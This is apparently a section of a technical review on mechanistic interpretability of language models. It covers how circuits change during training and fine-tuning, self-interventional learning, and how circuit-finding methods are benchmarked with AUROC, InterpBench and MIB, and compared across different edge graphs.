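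Individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 began to act as a Name Mover Head after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing ordered sequences, such as numbers or weekdays, lost this function just as a head in the last layer gained it. Task performance hardly changed while this happened.

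The steps of the IOI mechanism were more stable than the heads that carried them out. Tigges and colleagues worked out the mechanism in the finished model, then measured how much each step depended on the expected types of head. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating those heads by the effect of ablating all heads that could feed it. Once the circuit had formed, these shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that determine the answer, and they did not shift dramatically.

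However, these measures test only for the mechanism of the finished model. With a share of 50%, another mechanism that nobody looked for could have been active earlier. The tasks were also simple, and the models came from one family. Because the group intervened only on saved checkpoints, the results show when components appear and disappear but not which ones the model needed in order to learn.

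Fine-tuning also changes circuits. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and pronoun choice, and searched for circuits throughout. They measured change by adding up the shifts in each edge's effect. Circuits changed considerably even on tasks the models had already mastered, and attention components shifted more than MLP blocks. Some of the measured change may come from the search itself, since they used Edge Pruning, which finds partly different edges with each seed. Searching an unchanged model twice with different seeds would show how much.

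They then fine-tuned only the 800 components in the original circuit, each a single weight matrix, and froze all others. On arithmetic, this worked better than updating everything, but no better than updating 800 components chosen at random with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. The benefit therefore seems to come from training fewer weights and not from knowing the circuit.

The original circuit became a better guide than chance when the group enlarged it. The circuit of a model already fine-tuned without restrictions gave clearly better results than the original one. This suggests that the components a model uses before fine-tuning are only some of those it needs to learn more. However, finding the later circuit requires fine-tuning the model first.

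The original circuit may matter more when the aim is to change stored facts. The table shows how well the models forgot one kind of material and kept their accuracy on another task.

| Material to forget | Components updated | Forgetting | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| | Original circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
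| | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| | Original circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the larger advantage on biology to the stability of MLP blocks, which store much of a model's factual knowledge. This explanation is tentative because the difference is only two percentage points, measured on one dataset of each kind.

### Self-interventional learning

Self-interventional learning has a similar name but intervenes at a different time. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) introduced this method, in which a system disables its own components, records the effects and learns to predict the effects of interventions it has not tried. In the main experiments, these interventions act on a fixed circuit that Tomaszewski built by hand. A separate predictor does the learning, so the results do not show which components a network needs to learn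 a task.

The circuit has 24 components with known roles. Three are critical. Three pairs are redundant, like the inputs of an OR gate, and another three are synergistic, like those of an AND gate. The rest are replaceable by a standby duplicate, weak or without any function. With $C$ for the change in output that a removal causes, the interaction of components $i$ and $j$ is

$$J_{ij} = C_{ij} - C_i - C_j$$

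Suppose a redundant pair contributes 0.2. Removing one member changes nothing and removing both eliminates the contribution, so $J = 0.2$. If the pair is instead synergistic, removing either member or both loses the full 0.2, so $J = 0.2 - 0.4 = -0.2$.

For each of 20 fresh random seeds, the system carried out 88 interventions: all 24 single removals, 56 removals of pairs and 8 substitutions of one component for another. A fixed rule chose the pairs from the 276 possible. It favoured components with similar connections, correlated activity or large individual effects, and picked some pairs at random. The system had no access to the components' roles, and some pairs of each kind were withheld from it for the final test.

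Self-interventional learning identified the critical components perfectly, but so did direct removal of single components, gradient-based importance and a ranking by the size of the weights. The differences appeared on pairs. Tomaszewski scored how well each method ranked the true pairs above all others, with 1 as a perfect ranking:

| Relation | Self-interventional learning | Single removals added up |
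|---|---|---|
| Redundant pairs | 0.541 | 0.011 |
| Replaceable components | 0.746 | 0.064 |
| Synergistic pairs | 0.016 | 0.011 |

The baseline could not have done better on redundant or synergistic pairs because adding up single effects assumes that $J$ is zero for every pair, which leaves nothing to rank by. Its score of 0.011 is the share of true pairs, 3 out of 276. The comparison therefore shows that removing pairs reveals redundancy that single removals cannot, but not that the predictor is better than removing more pairs directly. On synergistic pairs, the method was not significantly better than the baseline.

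The prediction results are also mixed. Across all held-out pairs, the average error was 0.027 for the full method but only 0.004 for adding up single effects, because most pairs do not interact. On held-out pairs that do interact, adding up single effects was less accurate than the full method (0.054 against 0.028), but a predictor trained only on single removals had the lowest error, 0.021.

In further experiments over 30 other seeds, raising the number of pair removals from 4 to 56 cut the prediction error from 0.034 to 0.015. Choosing the pairs by a rule like the one above was no more efficient than choosing them at random. In related work on image classifiers, a system learned which repairs would protect a network against damage. It did better than testing the repairs directly on one dataset, by about half a percentage point, but not on a harder one with 82 seeds.

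### Costs, compensation and scale

Removing a component from a finished model takes one forward pass per batch of prompts, while removing it during training takes a whole training run. GPT-2 Small has a total of 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, so testing each one with three seeds would take 468 runs. Testing every pair with three seeds each would take 36,270 runs. Researchers have therefore tested a few hypotheses about parts they already knew instead of searching a large candidate set. Singh and colleagues, for example, needed a detailed account of the induction circuit to design their clamps.

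One of their own runs took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, and clamped runs took less time because they needed fewer training sequences. They estimate that a clamped training step takes about three times as much compute as evaluating a checkpoint, so clamping could even use less compute overall if the remaining part learns fast enough. Nobody knows yet whether this holds for large language models, whose circuits may not divide so cleanly into parts.

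Compensation is a greater problem during training than afterwards. When researchers ablate a head in a finished model, only existing backups can take over. When they ablate it from the start, other components can learn its function throughout training, as happened in the networks with a single second-layer head. A network that learns without a component may therefore still use it heavily when it is available. If the network fails to learn, there is stronger evidence that it needs the component, but the intervention may have disrupted training in some other way. When Singh and colleagues forced all first-layer heads to attend to the preceding token, learning slowed severely, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. Applying the same intervention to randomly chosen components of the same type would help show whether an effect comes from losing a particular function or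 from general disruption.

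## Scoring a method on benchmarks

Researchers score circuit-finding methods in two ways. They can run a method on a model whose circuit is already known and count how many of that circuit's edges it recovers, or they can measure how faithfully the method's circuits reproduce the model's output across a range of circuit sizes. The second test works on any model but, unlike the first, can't show that the method found the right edges.

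### The ROC curve over edges

Researchers score recovery by comparing the edges a method keeps with those in the reference circuit. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reference edges that the method keeps. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of edges outside the reference circuit that it keeps.

Suppose a model has ten edges, of which four are in the reference circuit (R) and six are not (x). A method ranks them from most to least important as R R x R x x R x x x. Keeping more and more edges from the top of the list gives these rates:

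| Edges kept | Reference edges | Other edges | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots the TPR against the FPR. The area under it, called AUROC or AUC, is

$$0.5\cdot\tfrac{1}{6} + 0.75\cdot\tfrac{2}{6} + 1\cdot\tfrac{3}{6} \approx 0.83$$

This is also the probability that a randomly chosen reference edge ranks above a randomly chosen other edge, so a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Here, 20 of the 24 such pairs are in the right order.

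A method can have a high area under the ROC curve and still return a poor circuit, because reference edges are rare. The reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues built for indirect object identification (IOI) contains 1,041 of the model's 32,923 edges. A method that keeps all 1,041 with an FPR of only 5% also keeps about 1,594 wrong edges, which make up most of its circuit.

A run of ACDC or of a mask search returns one circuit rather than a ranking, so researchers repeat the search with different thresholds or penalties and join the resulting points into a curve. Conmy and colleagues used a pessimistic staircase that rises only at points where a circuit was found. If a method returned a single circuit with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.1, the staircase would have an area of 0.45, while straight lines through the same point would give 0.70. An area below 0.5 therefore does not always mean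 a method is worse than chance.

### ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP in 2023

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over nodes, and with HISP, which scores heads using gradients. They tested the methods on three language tasks whose circuits had been found manually and on two models compiled with Tracr. Tracr turns a program written in RASP, a small programming language, into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known exactly. One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x", and the other reverses a list.

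The table gives the areas calculated over edges. The searches minimised the KL divergence from the full model for the language tasks and a squared error for the Tracr models.

| Task | Replacement value | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Corrupted | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| | Zero | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Greater-Than | Corrupted | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| | Zero | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
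| Docstring | Corrupted | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| | Zero | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| Tracr, share of "x" | Corrupted | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| | Zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Tracr, list reversal | Corrupted | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| | Zero | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

With corrupted activations, ACDC came first on all three language tasks, and it also came first when the group scored nodes instead of edges. But the order depended on what the search minimised. When the search used the logit difference on IOI, ACDC's area fell to 0.589 and HISP's rose to 0.836. Some of the figures need caution. HISP has the same area with both replacement values on four of the five tasks, which is odd because its formula contains the replacement value. The paper's text also says that ACDC has the largest area on list reversal, but in the table HISP is well ahead.

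On the Tracr models, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones and perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. A likely reason is that a compiled component can be essential and still have the same output on the original and corrupted prompts, so swapping them changes nothing. Replacing the output with zero reveals such a component. Conmy and colleagues had already randomised the position information in the corrupted runs, because otherwise they could not recover components that depend only on position.

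ACDC worked better with zero ablation on these two compiled models but worse with it on every language task, so compiled models are a poor guide to the best settings for ordinary ones.

The manual circuits have a different weakness in that they may be wrong. Conmy and colleagues built the edges of the IOI reference by connecting every head in one group with every head in the next, and they acknowledge that such circuits probably include superfluous edges and lack important ones. In the Docstring task, ACDC found a head that was missing from the manual circuit first used for evaluation. The researchers who had found that circuit later added the head because it improved performance. The head would have counted as an error when scored against the original circuit.

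### InterpBench

A better test would use models that are as messy as ordinary ones but have known circuits. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers trained for this purpose. Of these, 85 have circuits taken from Tracr programs, and the other has a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

Their training method extends interchange intervention training (IIT) to teach a new transformer the compiled model's circuit. The researcher assigns each component of the compiled model to a component in the same layer of the new transformer. The new transformer has up to four heads per layer, but Tracr usually needs only one or two, so some heads have no counterpart and should stay outside the circuit.

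Write $\mathcal{M}(b\,|\,V \leftarrow s)$ for the output of model $\mathcal{M}$ on prompt $b$ when component $V$ takes the value it has on another prompt $s$. Plain IIT makes the same swap in the compiled model $\mathcal{M}^H$ and the new model $\mathcal{M}^L$, and penalises any difference in their outputs:

$$\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\left(\mathcal{M}^H(b\,|\,V \leftarrow s),\ \mathcal{M}^L(b\,|\,\Pi(V) \leftarrow s)\right)$$

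where $\Pi(V)$ is the counterpart of $V$. A second term penalises wrong answers when nothing is swapped.

These two terms still allow components outside the circuit to influence the output, because IIT never intervenes on components without a counterpart. Suppose the network should compute $3x+2$. One component has a counterpart and outputs $3x$, while two spare components outside the circuit output $x$ and $2-x$. The sum is right for every $x$. With $b=1$ and $s=2$, swapping the first component gives $6+1+1=8$, which matches the compiled model under the same swap, so the network passes. But swapping the first spare component changes the output from 5 to $3+2+1=6$.

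Gupta and colleagues close the loophole with a strictness loss. For each component $U$ without a counterpart, and with $y_b$ for the correct output on $b$, it is

$$\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\left(y_b,\ \mathcal{M}^L(b\,|\,U \leftarrow s)\right)$$

This method is called strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). The 16 models in the main evaluation were trained until both kinds of swap gave the right output on every validation prompt. Many components outside the circuit still affected the output in models trained with plain IIT, but they hardly affected it in the SIIT models.

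The strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant, because swapping in its activation from another input changes nothing. Replacing such a component's activation with its mean is also harmless, but replacing it with zero can change the output. Gupta and colleagues saw effects outside the circuit when they used zeros, and they acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct. InterpBench is best suited to methods that use corrupted or mean activations.

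### What the realism gains

In a Tracr model, most weights and activations are zero. In the SIIT model that computes the share of "x", the weights of the first MLP block have nearly the same distribution as in a model trained normally on the task. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC at several thresholds on Tracr, SIIT and normally trained models, ablated everything outside the circuits it found, and recorded the accuracy. In 11 randomly chosen cases, accuracy in the SIIT models followed accuracy in the normal models more closely than accuracy in the Tracr models did. SIIT models are therefore better substitutes for normally trained models when testing ACDC, though other methods might behave differently on them.

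On the 16 main models, ACDC separated the edges significantly better than subnetwork probing over nodes. It also beat plain EAP, which did poorly. EAP-IG did not differ significantly from ACDC or from subnetwork probing over edges. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these models, but the lack of a significant difference on 16 models does not prove that the two methods perform equally well.

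The comparison may also be unfair to methods that rely on gradients. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT models, possibly because the models were trained until they made no errors, and suggest that these small gradients are why EAP and subnetwork probing did badly. Ordinary language models rarely make such confident predictions. They also perform many tasks at once, whereas each SIIT model performs only one.

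*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which uses a sparsity constraint to keep circuits small. The paper counts missed and superfluous edges separately in 16 InterpBench cases. Missed edges made up about 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, 75% of EAP-IG's and 72% of EAP's. CircuitLasso added fewer superfluous edges per case than EAP-IG (0.44 against 0.54) but missed more edges (1.90 against 1.65), a trade-off that AUROC does not show.

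In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried to add new cases by training models on 30 further programs with SIIT. Only eight passed their check, so known circuits are hard to produce. They held out 16 cases for testing and reran the older methods on them. One of their two methods learns from the known circuits of other models, then scores the edges of unseen models. It reached a median AUROC of 0.946. The other trains a small network separately for each case to produce a mask that preserves the model's output, and reached 0.950. Tan and colleagues describe both as competitive with the rerun methods and do not claim that either is the best. The middle half of the first method's scores ran from 0.841 to 0.980, so differences between cases were much larger than the gap between the two medians.

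### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Faithfulness can be scored in models whose circuits nobody designed. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published in 2025, scores it in four language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Its tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and grade-school science questions from the easy and challenging parts of the ARC dataset. The results cover only the 11 model-task pairs where the model is reasonably accurate, counting addition and subtraction as one task.

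Each prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, which supplies the replacement values in the test. For a circuit $\mathcal{C}$, the full model $\mathcal{N}$ and the model with everything replaced, written $\emptyset$, faithfulness is

$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it prefers the correct answer exactly as strongly as the model does.

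A method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, with a whole node counted as all its outgoing edges. Plotting $f$ against the share of edges $k$ gives a curve, and *MIB* defines two scores on it. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f=1$, and 0 is best:

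$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk$$

In practice, researchers average the heights at neighbouring sizes and multiply by the distance between them. Take three invented points, with $f$ equal to 0.6, 0.9 and 1 at $k$ equal to 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Then

$$\text{CPR} = 0.4\cdot\frac{0.6+0.9}{2} + 0.5\cdot\frac{0.9+1}{2} = 0.775$$

$$\text{CMD} = 0.4\cdot\frac{0.4+0.1}{2} + 0.5\cdot\frac{0.1+0}{2} = 0.125$$

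If another method's values are 1.4, 1.1 and 1, its CMD is also 0.125, but its CPR is 1.025. Its circuits prefer the correct answer more strongly than the model does, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD. CPR is better suited to finding components that help the model do a task well, and CMD to explaining how the model behaves.

Because the size axis is linear, large circuits dominate both scores. With MIB's ten sizes, recovering nothing at the four sizes up to 1% of the edges adds only about 0.014 to a method's CMD, while a deviation of 0.1 at 50% of the edges adds 0.04. The same arithmetic explains why random circuits score about 0.75 rather than 1. A method that recovers nothing until it keeps the whole model gets 0.499 from the stretch between 0.1% and 50% of the edges and 0.25 from the rest.

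### The ranking in 2025

The mask-learning entry was Li and Janson's UGS, which needed too much memory to run on more than three of the 11 pairs. The table gives CMD for those three pairs and AUROC for an additional InterpBench model trained to perform IOI. All methods used corrupted activations.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | AUROC, InterpBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
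| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The inputs version of EAP-IG, described earlier, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts. The activations version blends the model's activations one layer at a time, so with five blends in a 32-layer model, it needs about 160 forward passes instead of five.

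UGS did worse than the inputs version of EAP-IG only on multiple choice, where the search had only 110 prompts. That may be too few for a method that has to learn a number for every edge. The learned mask is therefore competitive on the pairs where it ran, but these results give no reason to prefer it to EAP-IG, which ran on every pair.

The average CMD over all 11 pairs was 0.070 for the inputs version, 0.082 for plain EAP and 0.089 for the activations version, but results differed greatly between tasks. On the challenging science questions in Llama-3.1, plain EAP scored 0.18, the inputs version 0.22 and the activations version 0.37.

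Patching each edge measures effects exactly, but it scored close to random on two of the three pairs. The benchmark's creators used fewer prompts for it because it is so slow, and they note that it still tests each edge in isolation. Searching with a different replacement value from the one used in the test also gave worse results. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP scored 0.03 with corrupted activations, 0.28 with means and 0.29 with learned constants. The last score is weak evidence about optimal ablation as Li and Janson propose it, because the constants were trained separately rather than together with a mask.

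The GPT-2 column also shows that some tests no longer distinguish between good methods. Every method except the random one scores 0.02 or 0.03.

### The BlackboxNLP shared task

BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, turned MIB into a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) covers eight methods from three teams in the circuit track. Entrants uploaded circuits or edge scores, and the organisers evaluated them on a private test set. For IOI, this set contains names and objects that do not occur in the public data.

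*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, tests two basic ways of combining methods into an ensemble. The parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. The sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as starting values for Edge Pruning, much like the hybrid of Gu and colleagues. A third entry averages all four sets of scores.

Another team, led by Nikankin, improved how edges are chosen after scoring. The sign of an EAP-IG score indicates whether an edge helps or harms the task, but for some edges that sign varies between prompts. The team recomputed the scores on resampled training prompts and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most helpful edges and chose the full set of edges by integer programming instead of adding them one by one. The remaining team scored entire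 paths from the input to the output.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
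| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| All four combined | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Stable signs and integer programming | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Ensembles, which Arad and colleagues consider a promising direction, mostly improve CPR. On IOI in GPT-2, combining all four methods raised CPR from 1.85 to 2.43 but left CMD at 0.03. Ensembling clearly improved CMD over the inputs version of EAP-IG only on multiple choice, from 0.08 to 0.04. The activations version alone scored 0.05 on that task, whose private test set has just 50 prompts.

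The sequential ensemble is the most direct test of whether training a mask improves on EAP-IG. It raised CPR on IOI by 0.52 in GPT-2 and 0.08 in Qwen-2.5 over the scores it started from, while CMD barely changed. The ensembles covered only these three pairs. The entry with stable signs covered nine and did well on most of them, but its CMD on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

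### Leaderboard results in 2026

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that its own method, MAttr, which learns importance scores by training, held first place in September 2026 when scoring edges, with an average score of 5.6. This must be a CPR, since a lower CMD is better, and it means that the circuits' preference for the correct answer was on average more than five times as strong as the model's. The paper's other results are all on the public test set.

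A month later, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared MAttr with their own method, JuntaLearner, in *Slaying the Hydra*. JuntaLearner gives each attention head a learnable number and draws sets of heads, with higher-numbered heads more likely to be drawn. It then patches each set with corrupted activations and raises the numbers of the heads whose removal does the most damage. The sets start large, so that a head and its backup can be removed together, and shrink during training. The method can also hold some later heads at their clean values so that they cannot compensate.

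On MIB's public test set, a single untuned run had a better CMD than MAttr's released circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that MAttr's circuits for IOI in GPT-2 overshoot substantially, which would explain how a method can rank first on CPR but not on CMD. They also show two faithfulness curves from a grammar task in Qwen3-1.7B. Both MIB scores are better for the circuits that recover the behaviour late and then overshoot. The other curve scores better on a measure they propose, which gives more weight to small circuits.

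Learned methods have therefore risen to the top of the CPR ranking. It is less clear whether they also lead on CMD, because the comparison in *Slaying the Hydra* comes from the developers of one of the two methods and uses a single run.

### A procedure for a new method

A fair benchmark of a new method can follow these steps:

1. **Test on known circuits first.** Run the method on InterpBench models with corrupted activations. Report missed and superfluous edges at a chosen circuit size as well as the AUROC, and give the result for each model, because one model cannot establish a ranking. In MIB's single InterpBench model, plain EAP beat the inputs version of EAP-IG, while across 16 models it did much worse. A method that learns from reference circuits also needs whole models held out, with closely related programs on the same side of the split, as Tan and colleagues arranged it.
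2. **Use separate prompts for searching, tuning and testing.** MIB provides all three. The test prompts should also contain names or wordings that the search never met, since a mask can adapt to its training prompts.
3. **Fix the test before running anything.** Choose the replacement value, the circuit sizes and the score in advance, and use the same replacement value in every search. Publish the whole faithfulness curve, so that readers can see overshoot and the behaviour of small circuits.
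4. **Tune every method equally.** Give each baseline as many trial runs as the new method, on the tuning prompts only. Tan and colleagues chose among 46 configurations by cross-validation on other cases and tuned their control separately. Had they picked the best configuration on the test cases, luck alone would have raised its score.
5. **Rerun the baselines.** *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) averages its own method over three seeds but copies the baseline scores from the MIB paper. Such scores can shift with the test set. EAP's CMD on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 is 0.18 in the MIB preprint and 0.09 on the private set, a larger difference than most of those between methods.
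6. **Repeat the search with several seeds and resampled prompts.** Methods such as EAP have almost no randomness of their own, so only a different sample of prompts shows how stable they are. Report the spread alongside the mean, and compare methods on the same cases.
7. **Include random circuits of the same sizes.** They show where the scale starts, which is near 0.75 for CMD and 0.5 for AUROC. MIB averages three random rankings.
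8. **Report compute.** State the time, the peak memory, the hardware and the number of prompts, and include the cost of tuning. Mark the pairs on which a method could not run, and compute averages only over pairs that all methods completed. Otherwise a method that ran only on easy pairs would appear to beat one that ran on all of them.

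## Comparing methods that search different sets of components

Benchmark scores are easiest to interpret when all methods choose from the same edges, but methods often search different sets of components. One method may score whole attention heads while another scores the edges between them, and two edge methods may divide the same model into different graphs. Their circuit sizes are then measured in different units, and a test that suits one kind of circuit may not suit the other.

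### Counting GPT-2 Small's edges

GPT-2 Small has 157 components that write to the residual stream: the token embedding, 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. The number of edges depends on how many separate inputs read from them. In *Circuit Condensation*, all heads in a layer share one input. The attention in layer $\ell$ can read from the embedding and from the 13 components in each earlier layer, which gives $1+13(\ell-1)$ edges. The MLP block in that layer can also read from the 12 heads beside it, so it has $13\ell$ edges. Over 12 layers, the edges into attention and into MLP blocks add up to

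$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\left(1+13(\ell-1)\right) = 12 + 13\cdot 66 = 870 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} 13\ell = 13\cdot 78 = 1{,}014$$

The final output reads from all 157 components, so the total is 870 + 1,014 + 157 = 2,041.

If every head has separate query, key and value inputs, each layer's attention has 36 inputs instead of one. This multiplies only the edges into attention:

| Inputs to each layer's attention | Edges into attention | Edges into MLP blocks | Edges into the output | Total |
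|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, shared by all heads | 870 | 1,014 | 157 | 2,041 |
| 12, one per head | 10,440 | 1,014 | 157 | 11,611 |
| 36, three per head | 31,320 | 1,014 | 157 | 32,491 |

Edge totals can differ even between studies that use the same inputs. Conmy and colleagues' benchmark has 32,923 edges, which is 432 more than the total in the last row, or three more for each of the 144 heads. The extra edges probably connect each head's three inputs to the head itself. Miller and colleagues note that their software library omits some edges of this kind that the original ACDC code includes.

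Now take a circuit of 200 edges in the coarsest graph, 150 of them into attention. It contains 200 of 2,041 edges, or 9.8%. In the finest graph, each edge into attention becomes 36 edges and the other 50 stay as they are:

$$150\cdot 36 + 50 = 5{,}450 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{5{,}450}{32{,}491} \approx 16.8\%$$

The percentage has risen by 7 points, although the model and the circuit are the same. The share would be 22.2% if all 200 edges led into attention and 0.6% if none did, so no single conversion factor works for all circuits. A claim that a method keeps "10% of edges" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the graph.

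### Sharing a graph or adapting a method

The most reliable remedy is to run every method on the same graph, as *Circuit Condensation* does with its frozen baselines. The researcher should first check that the graph reproduces the original model when all edges are open. In that paper, the graph's logits matched the original model's to within a relative error of $6\times10^{-4}$.

This remedy takes more compute on the finest graph, where ACDC needs up to 32,491 trials instead of 2,041, about 16 times as many. On the coarsest graph, no method can separate a head's query from its value or send a signal to only one head in a layer, which puts a method designed for fine distinctions at a disadvantage.

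Comparing methods on a shared graph usually requires adapting at least one of them, which can change how well it works. In *S³martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) adapted Edge Pruning to select nodes instead of edges, and it did no better than random selection. Miller and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing and the gradient-based head scores (HISP) to select edges instead of nodes. Both methods then recovered the reference circuits perfectly in tests on two compiled models.

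An adapted baseline therefore needs its own check. Researchers can use it to reproduce a published result or compare its scores with those from exact patching on a small graph, as *Circuit Condensation* did for its gradient-based baselines.

### Projecting results onto a common graph

Researchers can also leave each method unchanged and convert the finished circuits. This avoids weakening a method, but the conversion rule affects the result.

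Conmy and colleagues turned node circuits into edge circuits by including every edge between two nodes with high enough scores. Miller and colleagues point out that two nodes can both be important while the edge between them is not. When this happens, even a method that ranks the nodes perfectly will rank some edges wrongly, whatever the threshold.

Converting edge circuits to node circuits is unfair to edge methods. A circuit with one edge from each of GPT-2 Small's 157 components would contain only 0.5% of the edges in the finest graph but remove no nodes. Haider and colleagues compared methods by the share of nodes removed, a measure that favours their own node method. Edge Pruning uses node masks mainly to stabilise training, so its low score on that measure does not show that it failed at pruning edges.

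Converting from a coarse to a fine graph can also inflate the edge count. The 5,450 edges above include many that lead into heads whose output the circuit discards, and these edges cannot affect the result of a keep-only test. An edge is live if it lies on a path of kept edges from the embedding to the output. If the circuit keeps the output of only three of the 12 heads in each layer, at most $150\cdot 9 + 50 = 1{,}400$ edges are live, or 4.3% of the finest graph. Comparing circuits by their live edges is better, but it requires the full list of edges, and many papers publish only a total.

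### Scoring only the shared candidates

If two methods' candidate sets overlap, a researcher can compare the results on the components they share. Suppose that in a model with 144 attention heads, one method selects 20 heads and 6 MLP blocks, and another, which searches only heads, selects 25. The fair comparison is 20 against 25 of the 144 heads, with a note that the first method also selected 6 MLP blocks.

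A fair test treats the remaining components the same way for both methods. The manual circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) contains only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues regarded MLP blocks as part of the path between heads. If a test lets all MLP blocks run normally, a circuit of heads benefits from 12 components that are not counted in its size. Researchers can measure this benefit by testing both circuits twice, once with the MLP blocks running and once with them ablated.

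Restricted scoring also gives a method no credit for finding important components outside the overlap. The comparison should therefore list the components each method selected there and how much faithfulness falls when they are removed.

### A size measure for nodes, edges and neurons

*MIB* introduces a size measure that covers several granularities. It counts a node as all its outgoing edges, and part of a node as the corresponding fraction of those edges:

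$$|\mathcal{C}| = \sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}} \frac{|N_u \cap N_{\mathcal{C}}|}{|N_u|}$$

The sum runs over the circuit's edges. A neuron here is a single number in a component's output vector. $N_u$ is the set of neurons in component $u$, and $N_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. Dividing $|\mathcal{C}|$ by the number of edges in the model gives a percentage.

For example, the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small has 408 outgoing edges in the finest graph, with 37 to each of the 11 later layers and one to the output. If a circuit contains 192 of the block's 768 output numbers, the block counts as $408\cdot\tfrac{192}{768} = 102$ edges.

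The measure works without changing any method, but it is hard on node circuits. A head in the first layer counts as 409 edges and a head in the last layer as 2, although each is a single component. Many of the edges it counts are also not live. Take a circuit with the embedding, the first MLP block and two heads in each of layers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. In the finest graph, the outgoing edges of these components number

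$$445 + 408 + 2\,(372+298+224+150+76) = 3{,}093$$

or 9.5% of the graph. Only 193 of them are live: 1 into the MLP block, 180 into the ten heads and 12 into the output. That is 0.6%. In a keep-only test, the 193 edges and the 3,093 edges produce exactly the same output, because the other 2,900 lead into components whose output the test replaces anyway.

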